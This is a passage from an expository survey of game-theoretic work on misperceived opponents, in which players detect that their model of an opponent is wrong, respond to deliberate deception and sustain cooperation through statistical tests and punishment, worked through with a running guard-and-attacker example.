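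The basic rule is swap learning, from *Evolution of the perception about the opponent in hypergames* (Gharesifard and Cortés, 2010). Each player keeps a list of the outcomes in the order the player thinks the opponent prefers them. A rational opponent who moves from x to y must prefer y, so if the list has x above y, the player swaps them. Gharesifard and Cortés prove that this always reduces the mismatch between the list and the opponent's true ranking. One way to see why is that swapping two outcomes listed in the wrong order always lowers the total number of wrongly ordered pairs.

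The new list may still not explain the move. Players in these games look one step ahead, so a move that improves a player's position may be a bad idea if the opponent's best reply would leave that player worse off than before. Gharesifard and Cortés call such a reply a sanction. Gharesifard and Cortés (2011), in *Learning of equilibria and misperceptions in hypergames with perfect observations*, add steps to deal with sanctions. After the opponent moves from x to y, a player does the following:

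1. Change the list, if necessary, so that the opponent prefers y to x.
2. Check whether the opponent should have expected a sanction. If not, stop.
3. If so, either conclude that the opponent prefers even the sanctioned outcome to x (self-blaming), or conclude that the opponent wrongly thinks the player would not carry out the sanction (opponent-blaming).

In their example there are four outcomes. One player chooses the row and the other chooses the column.

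| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x1 | x2 |
| Row 2 | x3 | x4 |

Play is at x3 when the column player moves to x4. The row player believes the column player ranks the outcomes x1, x4, x3, x2, from best to worst, so the preference for x4 over x3 is no surprise. But the row player also thinks the column player expects a reply that moves play to x2, the worst outcome. If both beliefs were right, the column player should have stayed at x3. The row player can now conclude either that the column player prefers x2 to x3 or that the column player doesn't expect the reply.

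Both conclusions are true here. The column player prefers x2 to x3 and wrongly believes that the row player likes x4 best. Accepting either conclusion removes the contradiction, so a row player who accepts one has no reason to look for the other error.

Gharesifard and Cortés prove that the method always removes the contradiction. They also prove that repeated play converges to an equilibrium if all players are rational, see every move and use the method. The players may still have incorrect beliefs at that point, because play may reach an equilibrium before they have learned each other's preferences.

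The method would not help the guard. A rational attacker only moves from a defended site to an undefended one, which the guard's wrong model also predicts, so step 1 changes nothing. If the guard then follows, the attacker again gains nothing, which is no worse than before the move, so there is no sanction to explain and the method stops at step 2. The guard is wrong about how the attacker ranks an undefended A against an undefended B, and the method never reveals that ranking.

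### Errors made on purpose

All these methods assume that the opponent's moves are sincere. *Deception in Game Theory* (Davis, 2016) points out that the usual response to uncertainty is to gather more information, but an opponent who controls that information can use it to do more damage.

Suppose the guard knows that both sites are worth 3 but defends A three times in four as bait. While the attacker is still flipping a coin, the guard loses 1.5 a round on average wherever the guard stands, so the bait adds no loss. Once the attacker raids B every round, the guard loses 2.25 a round on average, which is 0.75 more. If the guard then moves to B for good, the guard loses nothing each time the attacker raids B again, which is 1.5 less than in a coin-flip round and makes up for two rounds of the extra loss.

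The guard also has to notice that the attacker has been deceived. Five raids on B in a row would be a reasonable sign, since an attacker flipping a coin would do this only one time in 32. But the guard loses 3.75 while waiting for them and needs three rounds of surprising the attacker to recover the loss, so an attacker who gives up after two foiled raids in a row comes out ahead.

An attacker who relies on long averages is much easier to deceive. Suppose the attacker estimates each site's value from its past raids there and always raids the site with the higher estimate. During the bait, B averages 2.25 and A averages 0.75. If the guard moves to B after n raids on it, the average for B takes 2n more raids to fall to 0.75. Over all 3n rounds, the guard loses an average of 0.75 a round, half the equilibrium loss.

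*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies this tactic against a learning algorithm that adds a bonus to its estimates of actions it has seldom tried. The deceiver first rewards one of the learner's actions to raise the learner's estimate of it, then switches to a strategy against which that action is a poor choice. The deceiver never falsifies a reward or breaks the rules. The paper proves that, in games meeting certain conditions, this tactic earns the deceiver more in total than the best fixed strategy announced in advance. The bonus would help the attacker against the guard's trick, because the attacker would occasionally try A and find it undefended.

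A deceiver can also plant a false preference in an opponent who uses swap learning. Gharesifard and Cortés (2011), in *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information*, call the victim the mark. Suppose the deceiver wants to stop the mark from moving from x to y. The mark will stay at x if the deceiver seems likely to answer y by moving to some outcome u that the mark likes less than x. The deceiver therefore makes a move to u once, starting from y or from an outcome that the mark's list ranks above y. The mark concludes that the deceiver prefers u and swaps the two entries, which puts u above y. The threat now looks real, although the deceiver may have no wish to carry it out. Swap learning guarantees improvement only against rational opponents, and the deceiver made a bad move on purpose. (The paper is mainly about deceivers who hide until that last move.)

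### Playing dumb

*Think Smart, Play Dumb* (Das, Eldosouky and Sengupta, 2020) models a chip designer who uses an outside factory. The factory may hide one of four types of malicious circuit, known as hardware trojans, in each chip. A trojan the designer misses is worth 1, 2, 4 or 12 to the factory, depending on its type, and the factory pays a fine if the designer finds one. The designer checks every chip in the first batches for all four types to learn the factory's habits, then tests only some chips, for two types each.

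Each player in the model misjudges probabilities. A probability p feels like

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α),

where α is between 0 and 1. A player with α = 1 reads probabilities correctly. For a player with α = 0.1, a 10% chance feels like 34% and a 70% chance like 41%, so likely and unlikely events seem much the same.

In the main simulation, the factory's real α is 0.5, but it does best by pretending α is 0.1. While pretending, it puts the most valuable trojan in most chips, and the designer learns to test mostly for that type and the least valuable one. When the real stage begins, the factory goes back to spreading its choices over all four types. It gains 1.31 a chip, compared with a loss of 0.50 a chip if it had played at 0.5 throughout.

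This comparison leaves out the cost of deceiving during the learning stage. A factory that played at 0.1 in both stages would lose 3.96 a chip. If the learning stage costs that much, each chip in it costs the factory 3.46 more than playing at 0.5, while each chip in the real stage gains it 1.81. The deception is then profitable only if the real stage has more than about 1.9 times as many chips as the learning stage.

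A factory that really has an α of 0.1 would leave the same record in the learning stage as one pretending to. Das and colleagues suggest that the designer repeat the learning stage later without warning. The designer's time limits how often this is possible. If 100 batches have to be finished in 280 hours, and a full check takes ten hours while a partial one takes one, the designer has time to check at most 20 batches fully and the rest partially.

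### Followers who imitate someone else

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a mixed strategy, and the follower sees it and then responds. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try different strategies and watch the responses, as the guard did by lowering p. A follower who realises the leader is doing this can give false responses.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two areas, and a poacher who loses 1 if caught. A type-A poacher gains 3 from a successful hunt in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2. A type-B poacher gains 1 in either area. The ranger gains about 1 from a catch, loses 1 if the poacher succeeds, and thinks the two types are equally likely.

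Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then averages 0 in either area. In the model, an indifferent poacher makes the choice that is better for the ranger, so the poacher goes to area 1 and the ranger averages 0.5. Against type B, the ranger should split the time equally between the areas, and both players average 0.

To find out which type is present, the ranger can patrol area 1 for 60% of the time. Type A should then choose area 1 and type B area 2. But a type-A poacher can go to area 2 during the test, earning −0.2 instead of 0.6. The ranger then splits the time equally, and the poacher goes back to area 1 and averages 1 instead of 0. The poacher loses 0.8 during the test and gains more than that in one later round.

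Gan and colleagues propose choosing patrols so that the imitation doesn't benefit the poacher. If the poacher seems to be type B, the ranger patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time. A real type-B poacher will then choose area 2. A type-A poacher would have to do the same to keep up the act, and would average about −1/3, so it no longer has a reason to pretend. The extra patrolling lowers the ranger's payoff against a real type B by 0.005, but the ranger averages 0.2475 over the two types, compared with 0 for a ranger who ignores the possibility of deception. With many types, even approximating the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

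Imitation can also help the leader. Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which both players would normally defect and get −2 each. If the follower pretends to enjoy mutual cooperation and acts accordingly, the leader will cooperate and both get −1 each.

In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower imitate any payoffs, and prove that it can bring about an outcome this way if and only if the leader gets at least the leader's security value. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) describes the consequence for security games, where a defender who learns from a deceitful attacker may end up with only the security value, which the defender could have had without knowing anything about the attacker.

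In a zero-sum game, this limit protects a leader who knows the payoffs. If the guard knows that both sites are worth 3, the security value is a loss of 1.5, and an attacker can't gain more than that by faking preferences. A guard who thinks B is worth 1 calculates the limit from the wrong values and loses 2.25 a round even if the attacker fakes nothing. The theorem shows that the attacker could not earn more by faking.

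Careless faking is easy to spot. If the attacker has real payoffs, there is a single value of p below which it hits A and above which it hits B. No payoffs could explain an attacker who hits B at p = 0.3, A at 0.5 and B again at 0.8. Birmpas and colleagues describe a general version of this check for games with more actions. A careful deceiver can still reach every outcome the theorem allows by giving responses that fit some set of payoffs.

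### When behaviour cannot settle the question

A player who imitates another type perfectly and never stops leaves the same record as a real player of that type, so no test of the record can tell them apart. Nor can a test of the record distinguish between different errors that lead to the same choice. An attacker who always hits B may value it highly or may think that A is empty. Evidence from outside the game, such as what the attacker has heard about A, can help.

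A player can tell some explanations apart by experimenting, but may see no reason to do so. In a case study based on an air-combat simulator, Davis found many deceptions that carried no risk for the deceiver. In each, the victim either could do nothing after discovering the truth or could discover it only by deliberately choosing a strategy that looked worse.

The losses a guard would take by pretending are also evidence of whether an apparent error is real. If an attacker has exploited the error for 100 rounds, a guard who was only pretending has given up 75 and would need to surprise the attacker in 50 rounds to recover it. That makes a real error more likely, provided the stakes stay the same. But a guard who expects a single round with stakes 100 times as high may have reason to pretend, as a pool shark loses small games to set up one large bet. Surprising the attacker in that round would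 save 150, enough to make up for 200 rounds of bait.

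## Responding once a mismatch is detected

After an alarm, the guard knows the forecast doesn't fit but rarely knows why, and still has to pick a site for the next round. The best response depends on what else the guard can be sure of and how much the guard would lose by responding wrongly.

### A fallback that needs no forecast

Suppose the guard no longer trusts any assumption about the attacker but is sure that neither site is worth more than 3. The guard can still keep the average loss to at most 1.5 a round by flipping a coin to choose which site to protect, because the calculation behind the true equilibrium works even if 3 is only an upper limit on each site's value. The guard doesn't need to know what B is worth or why the raids all hit it.

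If A is worth at most V_A and B at most V_B, the guard should defend A with probability V_A/(V_A + V_B). This caps the average loss at V_A V_B/(V_A + V_B), provided the limits are right. If A were worth 3 and B were really worth 9, a guard who flipped a coin could lose an average of 4.5 a round, while the right mix would lose 2.25. No mix protects against a raid through a tunnel the guard has never thought of. A guard whose model has just failed should therefore recheck both the limits and the list of possible moves.

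The table compares the average loss per round for four ways of playing after the alarm.

| Guard's play after the alarm | B is worth 3 and the attacker keeps hitting it | B is worth 3 and the attacker picks the better target | B is worth 1 after all and the attacker picks the better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A in three rounds out of four | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Flip a coin | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
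| Defend B in six rounds out of ten | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Always defend B | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The last column shows the guard's loss from a false alarm. Once the attacker has adapted, switching to a coin flip reduces the guard's loss by 0.75 a round if B is worth 3 and increases it by 0.75 if B is worth 1. The guard should therefore switch if the higher value seems more likely than not. A false alarm does no damage until the attacker notices the change, because an attacker who still plays the forecast mix takes 0.75 a round whether or not the guard has switched.

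The coin flip is also the harshest punishment available to the guard. In a zero-sum game, the mix that limits the guard's loss also limits the attacker's gain, so threatening revenge adds nothing. The guard might instead be able to withdraw, for example by moving the goods elsewhere. Withdrawing makes sense if the guard loses less than 1.5 a round by doing so.

A guard who has worked out the real value of B could also hide the discovery and wait at B for the next raid. This exploits the attacker's false confidence, but the attacker will soon notice. The attacker expects to find the guard at B one round in four, so each foiled raid is four times as likely if the guard has moved there for good. After three foiled raids in a row, the likelihood ratio is 64, above a threshold of 20. If the attacker switches to A while the guard stays at B, the guard loses 3 a round.

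### Replacing the model

A guard who falls back permanently gives up any gains from a better model, and a player who keeps a bad model may prepare for the wrong threat. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread through computer networks worldwide in 2017. Researchers first mistook it for a version of Petya, which locked files for ransom, so many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. NotPetya was designed to destroy data, and the wrong model delayed an effective response.

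Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule for when to drop a model and what to replace it with. A decision-maker gives each candidate model a weight, sets a threshold, and at first uses only the model with the most weight. If that model gave the news a probability above the threshold, the decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the decision-maker multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability it gave the news and adopts the model that now has the most weight. Ortoleva's example is an investor who handles ordinary market news by Bayes' rule but looks for a new economic model after a crash that was very unlikely under the old one.

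Suppose the guard gives a weight of 90% to the three-quarters forecast and 10% to "always B", and sets the threshold at 5%. Eleven straight raids on B had a 4.2% chance under the forecast, which is below the threshold, so the guard returns to the list of models. The new weights are 0.9 × 0.042 = 0.038 for the forecast and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "always B", so the guard switches to "always B". If "always B" had started with a weight of only 1%, the forecast would still have the higher weight, 0.042 against 0.01, and the guard would adopt it again. If "always B" were not on the list, the guard could never adopt it under this rule.

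The guard also has to decide what evidence should make it reopen the list of models. A threshold on the probability of the exact sequence of raids would have the same fault as Li and colleagues' cut-off of 0.05 on the likelihood, because any long sequence falls below it. Even eight raids on B and three on A, which is close to the forecast, would make the guard reopen the list. This would be harmless here, because "always B" gave the three raids on A zero probability and the guard would return to the forecast. With a larger list, the guard could switch between similar models for no good reason.

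Ortoleva derives the rule from conditions on a person's choices. The new condition applies when reactions to news form a circle. If news of X would make someone certain of Y, news of Y would make them certain of Z, and news of Z would make them certain of X, then their preferences must be the same after each piece of news. Ortoleva proves that people who meet this condition and some standard ones behave exactly as the rule describes. With a threshold of zero, they follow Bayes' rule whenever it applies, but Ortoleva's rule also covers news they had thought impossible. It would therefore help the guard at the stocktake if a loss of 3 at B was possible under some model on the list.

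Someone who abandons Bayes' rule can accept a series of bets, known as a Dutch book, that each look fair at the time but together lose money whatever happens. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows that these losses are small if changes of model are rare.

### Searching for a model at random

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had already studied players who test and replace their models in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). Each player starts with a hypothesis about how often the opponent chooses each action, and plays a near-best response to it. After a fixed number of rounds, the player compares the hypothesis with the opponent's recent play. If that play isn't too improbable under the hypothesis, the player keeps the hypothesis and tests it again later. Otherwise the player picks a new one at random from all possible mixes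 of actions. With suitable settings, two players who both do this play close to an equilibrium nearly all the time, although neither knows anything about the other's payoffs or strategy at the start.

Foster and Young (2006) explain why this works in *Regret testing*. Players who find a near-equilibrium by random search tend to stay there, because they keep a hypothesis until the evidence against it is strong. Random search also stops them from getting stuck in a cycle of responses to each other. It avoids a limit proved by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, who showed that players who remember only a limited number of past rounds and don't use the opponent's payoffs cannot be sure of settling near an equilibrium in every game.

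If both players use random search, they will spend most of their time near a state in which the guard is equally likely to protect either site, because the guard's mix makes the attacker indifferent between the sites and the attacker values both at 3. The attacker's mix makes the guard indifferent under the guard's believed values, so three raids in four hit B. The guard loses 1.5 a round on average, the same as in the true equilibrium, even though the guard still thinks B is worth 1.

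The guard can lose a lot while searching for a new hypothesis. Suppose the guard rejects the forecast after eleven raids on B and picks a new probability for B at random between 0 and 1. By the guard's numbers, A is the better site to defend if this probability is below 0.75, so the guard would defend A under three in four new hypotheses. The attacker would then take 3 a round until the next test. Only hypotheses above about 0.76 would pass that test after eleven more raids on B, so the guard would try three unsuitable ones on average, actually losing about 33 on each. Foster and Young's results don't cover an attacker who exploits the search in this way.

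Their later rule, regret testing, doesn't require a player to observe the opponent. The player mostly follows a chosen mix, but in a small share of rounds picks an action at random. If one of the actions did markedly better in those rounds than the mix did in the others, the player chooses a new mix, partly at random. A guard using this rule would react to the constant raids on B even though the average recorded loss of 0.75 matches the forecast. In the random rounds, the recorded loss would average 1 at A and 0 at B. Because the loss at B is well below the mix's 0.75, the guard would choose a new mix.

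*Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) combines the two ideas. Players replace a belief when it fails a test. They also sometimes replace a belief that has passed, and do so more often when their payoffs are low. Play again converges to approximate equilibria.

### Adapting without an alarm

A player can also keep adjusting without waiting to detect a mismatch. Hammar and colleagues model a network defender who sees only a stream of security alerts and doesn't know how many servers an attacker controls. At each step, the defender can either carry on or restore the servers, which interrupts service. The defender assigns a probability to each of several models of the game, all of which may be wrong. After every step, the defender updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the next action by simulating a short way ahead.

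Hammar and colleagues tested the method on a replica of a company network with 64 virtual servers and ten types of attack. It beat Snort, a widely used intrusion-detection system, on several measures, including the share of attacks blocked. They also prove that the defender's beliefs converge to the best-fitting models, though, as with a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the best fit may be poor. Constant updating can follow an attacker who switches between listed behaviours, but the defender needs a separate check to notice an attacker whose behaviour is not listed.

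### Refusing a sender who is too clever

Alon and colleagues built a mismatch check for an agent that can't model its opponent even in principle. Their agent, ℵ-IPOMDP, updates its beliefs about the opponent as an ordinary interactive-POMDP agent would, but also tests whether any opponent it can model would behave like this one. The aleph (ℵ) stands for the opponents it can't model.

The main test is an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

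The receiver can imagine only simple senders, who either make random offers or want to keep a minimum share of 0.1 or 0.5 of the unit. Senders with a minimum share start with very low offers and raise them after each refusal, so the receiver should turn down their low offers. A random sender's offers don't depend on the receiver's replies, so the receiver should accept any offer from that sender.

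A more sophisticated sender, which can simulate the receiver's reasoning, also has a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5 but poses as a random sender. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would almost never make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver, now convinced that the offers are random, keeps accepting them. Low offers don't change its mind, because a random sender is as likely to produce one sequence as any other. The sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, and the higher figure is for the sender with a threshold of 0.5.

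The receiver can detect the bluff from features of the sequence other than its likelihood, such as the sum of the offers. Twelve offers of 0.1 are as likely as any other sequence of twelve from a random sender, but they add up to 1.2, while twelve random offers add up to 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The receiver therefore runs two checks for each type of sender it can imagine.

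In the typicality check, the receiver tests the pattern of offers. It simulates many sequences of offers from the type in question, compresses each one with gzip, a standard file compression program, and does the same to the real sequence. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a sender who keeps repeating the same low offer will stand out. The receiver tolerates results between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated results, where δ is a setting. For opponents whose actions don't depend on the past, the receiver can instead check that each action's frequency is close to the predicted one.

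The reward check compares the receiver's total earnings so far with the totals in simulated games against the same type. A second setting, ω, fixes the tolerated range in the same way. The check also fails if the receiver has earned more than this range allows, though Alon and colleagues note that a designer could switch off this upper limit.

Once a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game, because it assumes opponents can't change type. If no type is left, the receiver refuses every further offer. Refusing an offer of 0.2 leaves the receiver worse off in that round, so the threat to refuse would be hard to believe if the receiver judged each offer separately. The threat works because the receiver is built to refuse and the sender knows this.

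The sender responds by staying just inside the limits. It still poses as a random sender, but it makes higher and more varied offers, so that the total is large enough and the sequence doesn't compress too well. At δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's falls by more than 40%. This ratio measures inequality, so it could fall even if both players earned less. Alon and colleagues describe the outcome as fairer but potentially less lucrative.

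If the receiver accepts everything, ω = 0.3 tolerates total offers between 5.4 and 6.6 over twelve rounds. By a rough calculation, a random sender's offers fall in this range about 40% of the time. To stay within it, a deceiver must give away at least 5.4 units in all, or 0.45 a round. A deceiver that values only what it keeps above 0.1 still gains 0.45 a round, but one with a threshold of 0.5 gains only 0.05, so it has almost no reason to play.

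### The cost of suspicion

The main weakness of the design is that it often rejects honest senders. At ω = 0.3, the accepted range contains about 40% of random totals, so an honest random sender fails any single reward check more than half the time. The receiver repeats the check every round and never readmits a type it has ruled out. A random sender doesn't change its behaviour after a refusal, so refusing its offers deters nothing and ends the receiver's income. If the receiver stops accepting after three offers, it loses about 4.5 of the 6 units it could have expected.

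Alon and colleagues simulated three senders against every combination of five values of δ and five of ω. With the random sender, strict settings caused false alarms that cut the receiver's average reward. The deceiver with the 0.5 threshold played only when both settings were loose. The deceiver with the 0.1 threshold stayed within the limits until they made its offers unprofitable, then set off the alarm. Against this sender, some settings hardly changed the receiver's earnings compared with a game without checks, while others more than halved them.

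No setting was best against all three senders. The choice depends on how often the receiver expects to meet each kind, and the designer has to supply that estimate. (A designer should also check the direction of the settings. Alon and colleagues' text sometimes describes a small ω as the strict one, but their algorithm tolerates a narrower range as ω rises.)

The sender in these simulations knows the checks in full and can predict exactly when the alarm will go off. Alon and colleagues compare this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The checks limit how much the sender can gain by lying, but they don't make it honest. Alon and colleagues also suggest preparing for a sender who is generous until the last few rounds and then betrays the receiver, when there is little future income left to refuse.

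### When the deceiver meets a deeper opponent

Alon and colleagues also tested the agent in a zero-sum game. One of two payoff tables applies throughout, each with probability one half. A row player chooses top or bottom, and at the same time a column player chooses left, middle or right. The tables list the row player's gains, which are the column player's losses.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
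| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In the cases that matter here, only the row player knows which game applies. The players see each other's choices but learn their payoffs only after 12 rounds. A simple row player, who assumes that the column player chooses at random, plays top in game 1, where top averages 2 and bottom averages 2/3, and plays bottom in game 2. A column player who expects this and sees top concludes that they are in game 1, chooses middle and loses nothing.

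A deceptive row player in game 1 opens with bottom. The column player concludes that they are in game 2 and chooses left, which would be safe there but loses 4 in game 1. The two players' payoffs differ by 7 on average, and the largest possible difference in a round is 8.

If the column player reasons one level deeper than the deceiver, it expects the trick. When the row player chooses bottom in game 1, this column player chooses right and gains 2. The deceiver can't imagine such an opponent and attributes the odd choices to noise, so it continues to lose.

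Since nobody sees the payoffs until the end, only the typicality check is useful, and the deceiver runs it on how often the column player chooses each column. These choices fit none of the types the deceiver can imagine, so the check detects a mismatch. The deceiver then plays the row with the higher minimum payoff. In game 1 this is top, which has a minimum of 0, compared with −2 for the other row, and is also the honest choice. The column player's best reply is middle, and both get 0. Here the mechanism protects a would-be deceiver from a deeper one, but it doesn't protect the simple column player whom the would-be deceiver set out to fool.

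### Punishment as a way to sustain cooperation

A refusal that lasts forever, like the receiver's, is a grim trigger. Game theorists use it to explain how selfish players can cooperate. If the game repeats forever and players care enough about the future, each will stick to a cooperative plan because departing from it would bring permanent punishment. The classical version of this result, the folk theorem, assumes that everyone sees every departure. Players who have agreed to randomise see only each other's actions, so an unusual run of actions might be cheating or luck.

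*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) replaces the perfect observer with a statistical test. Its real example is anti-doping rules. Officials can't watch athletes all the time, so they track blood and other markers over the years and act when natural variation is no longer a plausible explanation. In the model, players agree on a mix of actions for each player, test whether everyone's actions fit it, and switch permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game as soon as any test fails.

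The tests must meet two conditions. If everyone cooperates, the chance that any test ever fails must be at most γ. If someone departs from the agreed mix by at least ε, the average time until a test fails must be finite. The size of a departure is the largest difference it makes to the probability of any set of actions. Smaller departures may go unnoticed, but when payoffs run from 0 to 1 they can gain a player at most ε per round.

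Let v be a player's payoff from cooperating, u the payoff under punishment and m the highest payoff possible in one round. The discount factor β is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, and τ is the longest average time that a departure of size ε can last before detection. Capitaine and colleagues prove that cooperation can survive if, for every player,

β^τ ≥ (m − (1 − γ)v) / (m − u).

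Each player then earns between (1 − γ)v and v on average, and nobody can gain more than ε + γ by departing from the plan.

Slow detection makes this condition much harder to satisfy. Suppose m = 1, v = 0.6 and u = 0.2. If players see every departure at once and there are no false alarms, a discount factor β of 0.5 is enough. If γ is 0.05 and detection takes 23 rounds, as it did when the attacker tested for a biased guard, β must be at least 0.973.

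Capitaine and colleagues give two tests that players could use. One of them, the running test, compares the agreed mix with the frequencies observed so far and multiplies the likelihood ratios together after every action. If a player is supposed to choose B three times in four but always chooses it, the result after n rounds is (4/3)^n/(n + 1), the same as for the guard's averaged test. With two players and γ = 0.05, punishment starts when the result reaches 40, which happens on the 25th round for this player.

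The block test divides the game into blocks of equal length. After each block, players compare the frequencies within it to the agreed mix, then discard the record and start again.

| | Running test | Block test |
|---|---|---|
| Record used | Everything so far | The latest block only |
| Departures covered | Switching to another fixed mix | Any, including changing tactics |
| Chance of ever punishing a cooperative player | At most γ | 100% in the long run, if the agreed mixes are random |
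| When cooperation is the best choice | At the start of the game | At nearly any point in the game |

Because the running test keeps old records, a player who has cooperated for a long time can cheat for a while before failing the test. The block test discards old records, so players can't use them to offset later cheating. They can still put their highest-payoff actions at the start of a block, but they gain little from this if blocks are short relative to their patience.

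Under the block test, a false alarm will eventually trigger punishment and end cooperation. If each block has a 1% chance of a false alarm, cooperation has an even chance of lasting 69 blocks. Capitaine and colleagues show that this barely affects total payoffs if the alarm usually comes so late that players have heavily discounted the loss. They recommend the running test when players dislike risk or care about fairness.

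The guarantee for the block test is also far from practical. For two players with two actions each and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires blocks of about 1.1 million rounds, and players must value a payoff at the end of a block at more than 99% of its value at the start. The formula has to cover every game, so a particular game may need only much shorter blocks.

The theory also assumes that the players share a correct model of the game and have agreed on a plan. A player with a wrong model can't be sure that a failed test means misconduct. The attacker facing the guard has broken no agreement. In the couple's game, a boy who punished the girl for turning up at the boxing match would be punishing her for his own mistake about what she likes.

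### Harsh and graded responses

Permanent punishment is the strongest deterrent, but it makes a single false alarm as damaging as a proven betrayal. The milder options Alon and colleagues mention include tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the opponent's last move, and a warning shot if the players can communicate. They also suggest that their checks could measure a degree of fit instead of giving a yes-or-no result, so that a doubtful record would lead to a weaker response.

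Temporary punishment can deter cheating if it lasts long enough. With the payoffs above, a cheat who earns 1 a round instead of 0.6 for 23 rounds gains 9.2. Each round of punishment lowers the cheat's payoff by 0.4, so the punishment has to last more than 23 rounds. More generally, when a round of punishment reduces the payoff by as much as a round of cheating raises it, the punishment must last longer than detection takes, so faster tests allow milder punishments.

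Temporary punishment greatly reduces the losses from false alarms. Suppose a false alarm occurs once in 1,000 rounds of cooperation and punishment lasts 30 rounds. Each player then loses 12 per alarm, or 2% of the 600 they earn in those 1,000 rounds. Permanent punishment would cut their payoffs by two thirds from the first false alarm onwards. Similarly, the receiver in the ultimatum game could refuse two or three offers and then restart its checks. It would lose little against a random sender, and a deceiver would still lose some income each time it set off the alarm.

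For the guard, a graded response means moving part of the way towards the coin flip. If the guard defends A in five rounds out of eight, then once the attacker has adapted, it loses 1.875 a round if B is worth 3 and 1.125 if B is worth 1. Either loss is 0.375 more than the guard's lowest possible loss if it knew B's value, while the three-quarters mix and the coin flip can each be 0.75 worse. If the guard can assign a probability to the higher value, however, the compromise never has a lower average loss than both extremes. The average loss changes in a straight line between the two mixes, so the guard should choose whichever mix has the lower average loss. The compromise is useful only while the guard has no idea how likely the higher value is.

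## Planning a deception that may be noticed

An attacker who expects the guard to run tests and respond to alarms can take both into account when planning. Suppose the guard still thinks B is worth 1 and defends A in three rounds out of four. Hitting B every time earns the attacker the most per round, but it also departs furthest from the guard's forecast, so it sets off the alarm soonest.

### Earning more or lasting longer

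If the attacker hits B with probability r, it earns 0.75 + 1.5r a round on average. The guard needs about 3.0 units of evidence to reject the forecast, and each round adds the KL divergence between r and the forecast of 3/4. At r = 0.9 the divergence is 0.072, so the alarm comes after about 41 rounds. At r = 0.75 the attacker does what the guard expects, and only a false alarm can stop it. The attacker still earns 1.875 a round, more than the 1.5 it would earn at the true equilibrium, because the guard spends too much time at A.

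The totals below assume that the guard flips a coin after an alarm, which leaves the attacker with 1.5 a round from then on.

| Share of raids on B | Gain per round before the alarm | Average rounds before the alarm | Total over 10 rounds | Total over 20 rounds | Total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.25 | 11 | 22.5 | 38.25 | 158.25 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 41 | 21 | 42 | 174.6 |
| 75% | 1.875 | Never | 18.75 | 37.5 | 187.5 |

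The best rate of hitting B falls as the horizon grows. Of the three rates, hitting B every time is best in games of up to 13 rounds, 90% is best from 14 to 65 rounds, and the undetectable rate is best after that. The horizon might be the number of rounds left before the stocktake, when the guard will learn the true losses anyway. An attacker who expects a stocktake next week should hit B more often than one who expects it next year.

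These totals assume that the alarm always comes at the average detection time. Over 20 rounds this makes little difference. At the 90% rate, the alarm can come within 20 rounds only if the first 17 raids all hit B, which happens one time in six, and the true average total is about 41.7 instead of 42. The error is larger when the average detection time is close to the horizon. A rate of 85% takes about 100 rounds to detect, so under this assumption the attacker earns 202.5 over 100 rounds. But by a rough calculation the alarm comes before round 100 about six times in ten, and the attacker averages only about 189. A rate of 82% does better, at about 195, because the alarm is less likely to come before round 100.

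The best rate moves closer to 75% over longer horizons. The evidence per round grows roughly with the square of the gap between the rate and the forecast, so an attacker must halve the gap to stay hidden four times as long. A rate of 76% takes about 11,000 rounds to detect.

An attacker who knows which test the guard uses can do better than with any fixed rate. If the alarm goes off after eleven straight raids on B, the attacker can raid A every eleventh round without triggering it and earn 2.11 a round. A guard who instead compared this pattern with a forecast of raids on B ten times in eleven would notice it in about 36 rounds, so the plan depends on the attacker knowing the test. The sender who posed as random in the ultimatum game likewise exploited its knowledge of the receiver's limits.

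### Opponents who predict from past counts

The guard above keeps to one strategy until an alarm sounds. Other opponents adjust after every round, and a deceiver can steer them. Ahmadi and colleagues study opponents who respond only to how often the deceiver has played each action. Their main example is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), in which the opponent picks the action that would have earned the most against all the deceiver's past actions. This rule would be sensible if the deceiver drew each action independently from a fixed mix, as the opponent wrongly believes.

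The deception bonus measures the advantage of exploiting the opponent's mistake. It is the total payoff from the best sequence of actions against the opponent, minus the total from the best fixed mixed strategy that the deceiver could announce in advance. This second total is what a leader would earn in a Stackelberg game.

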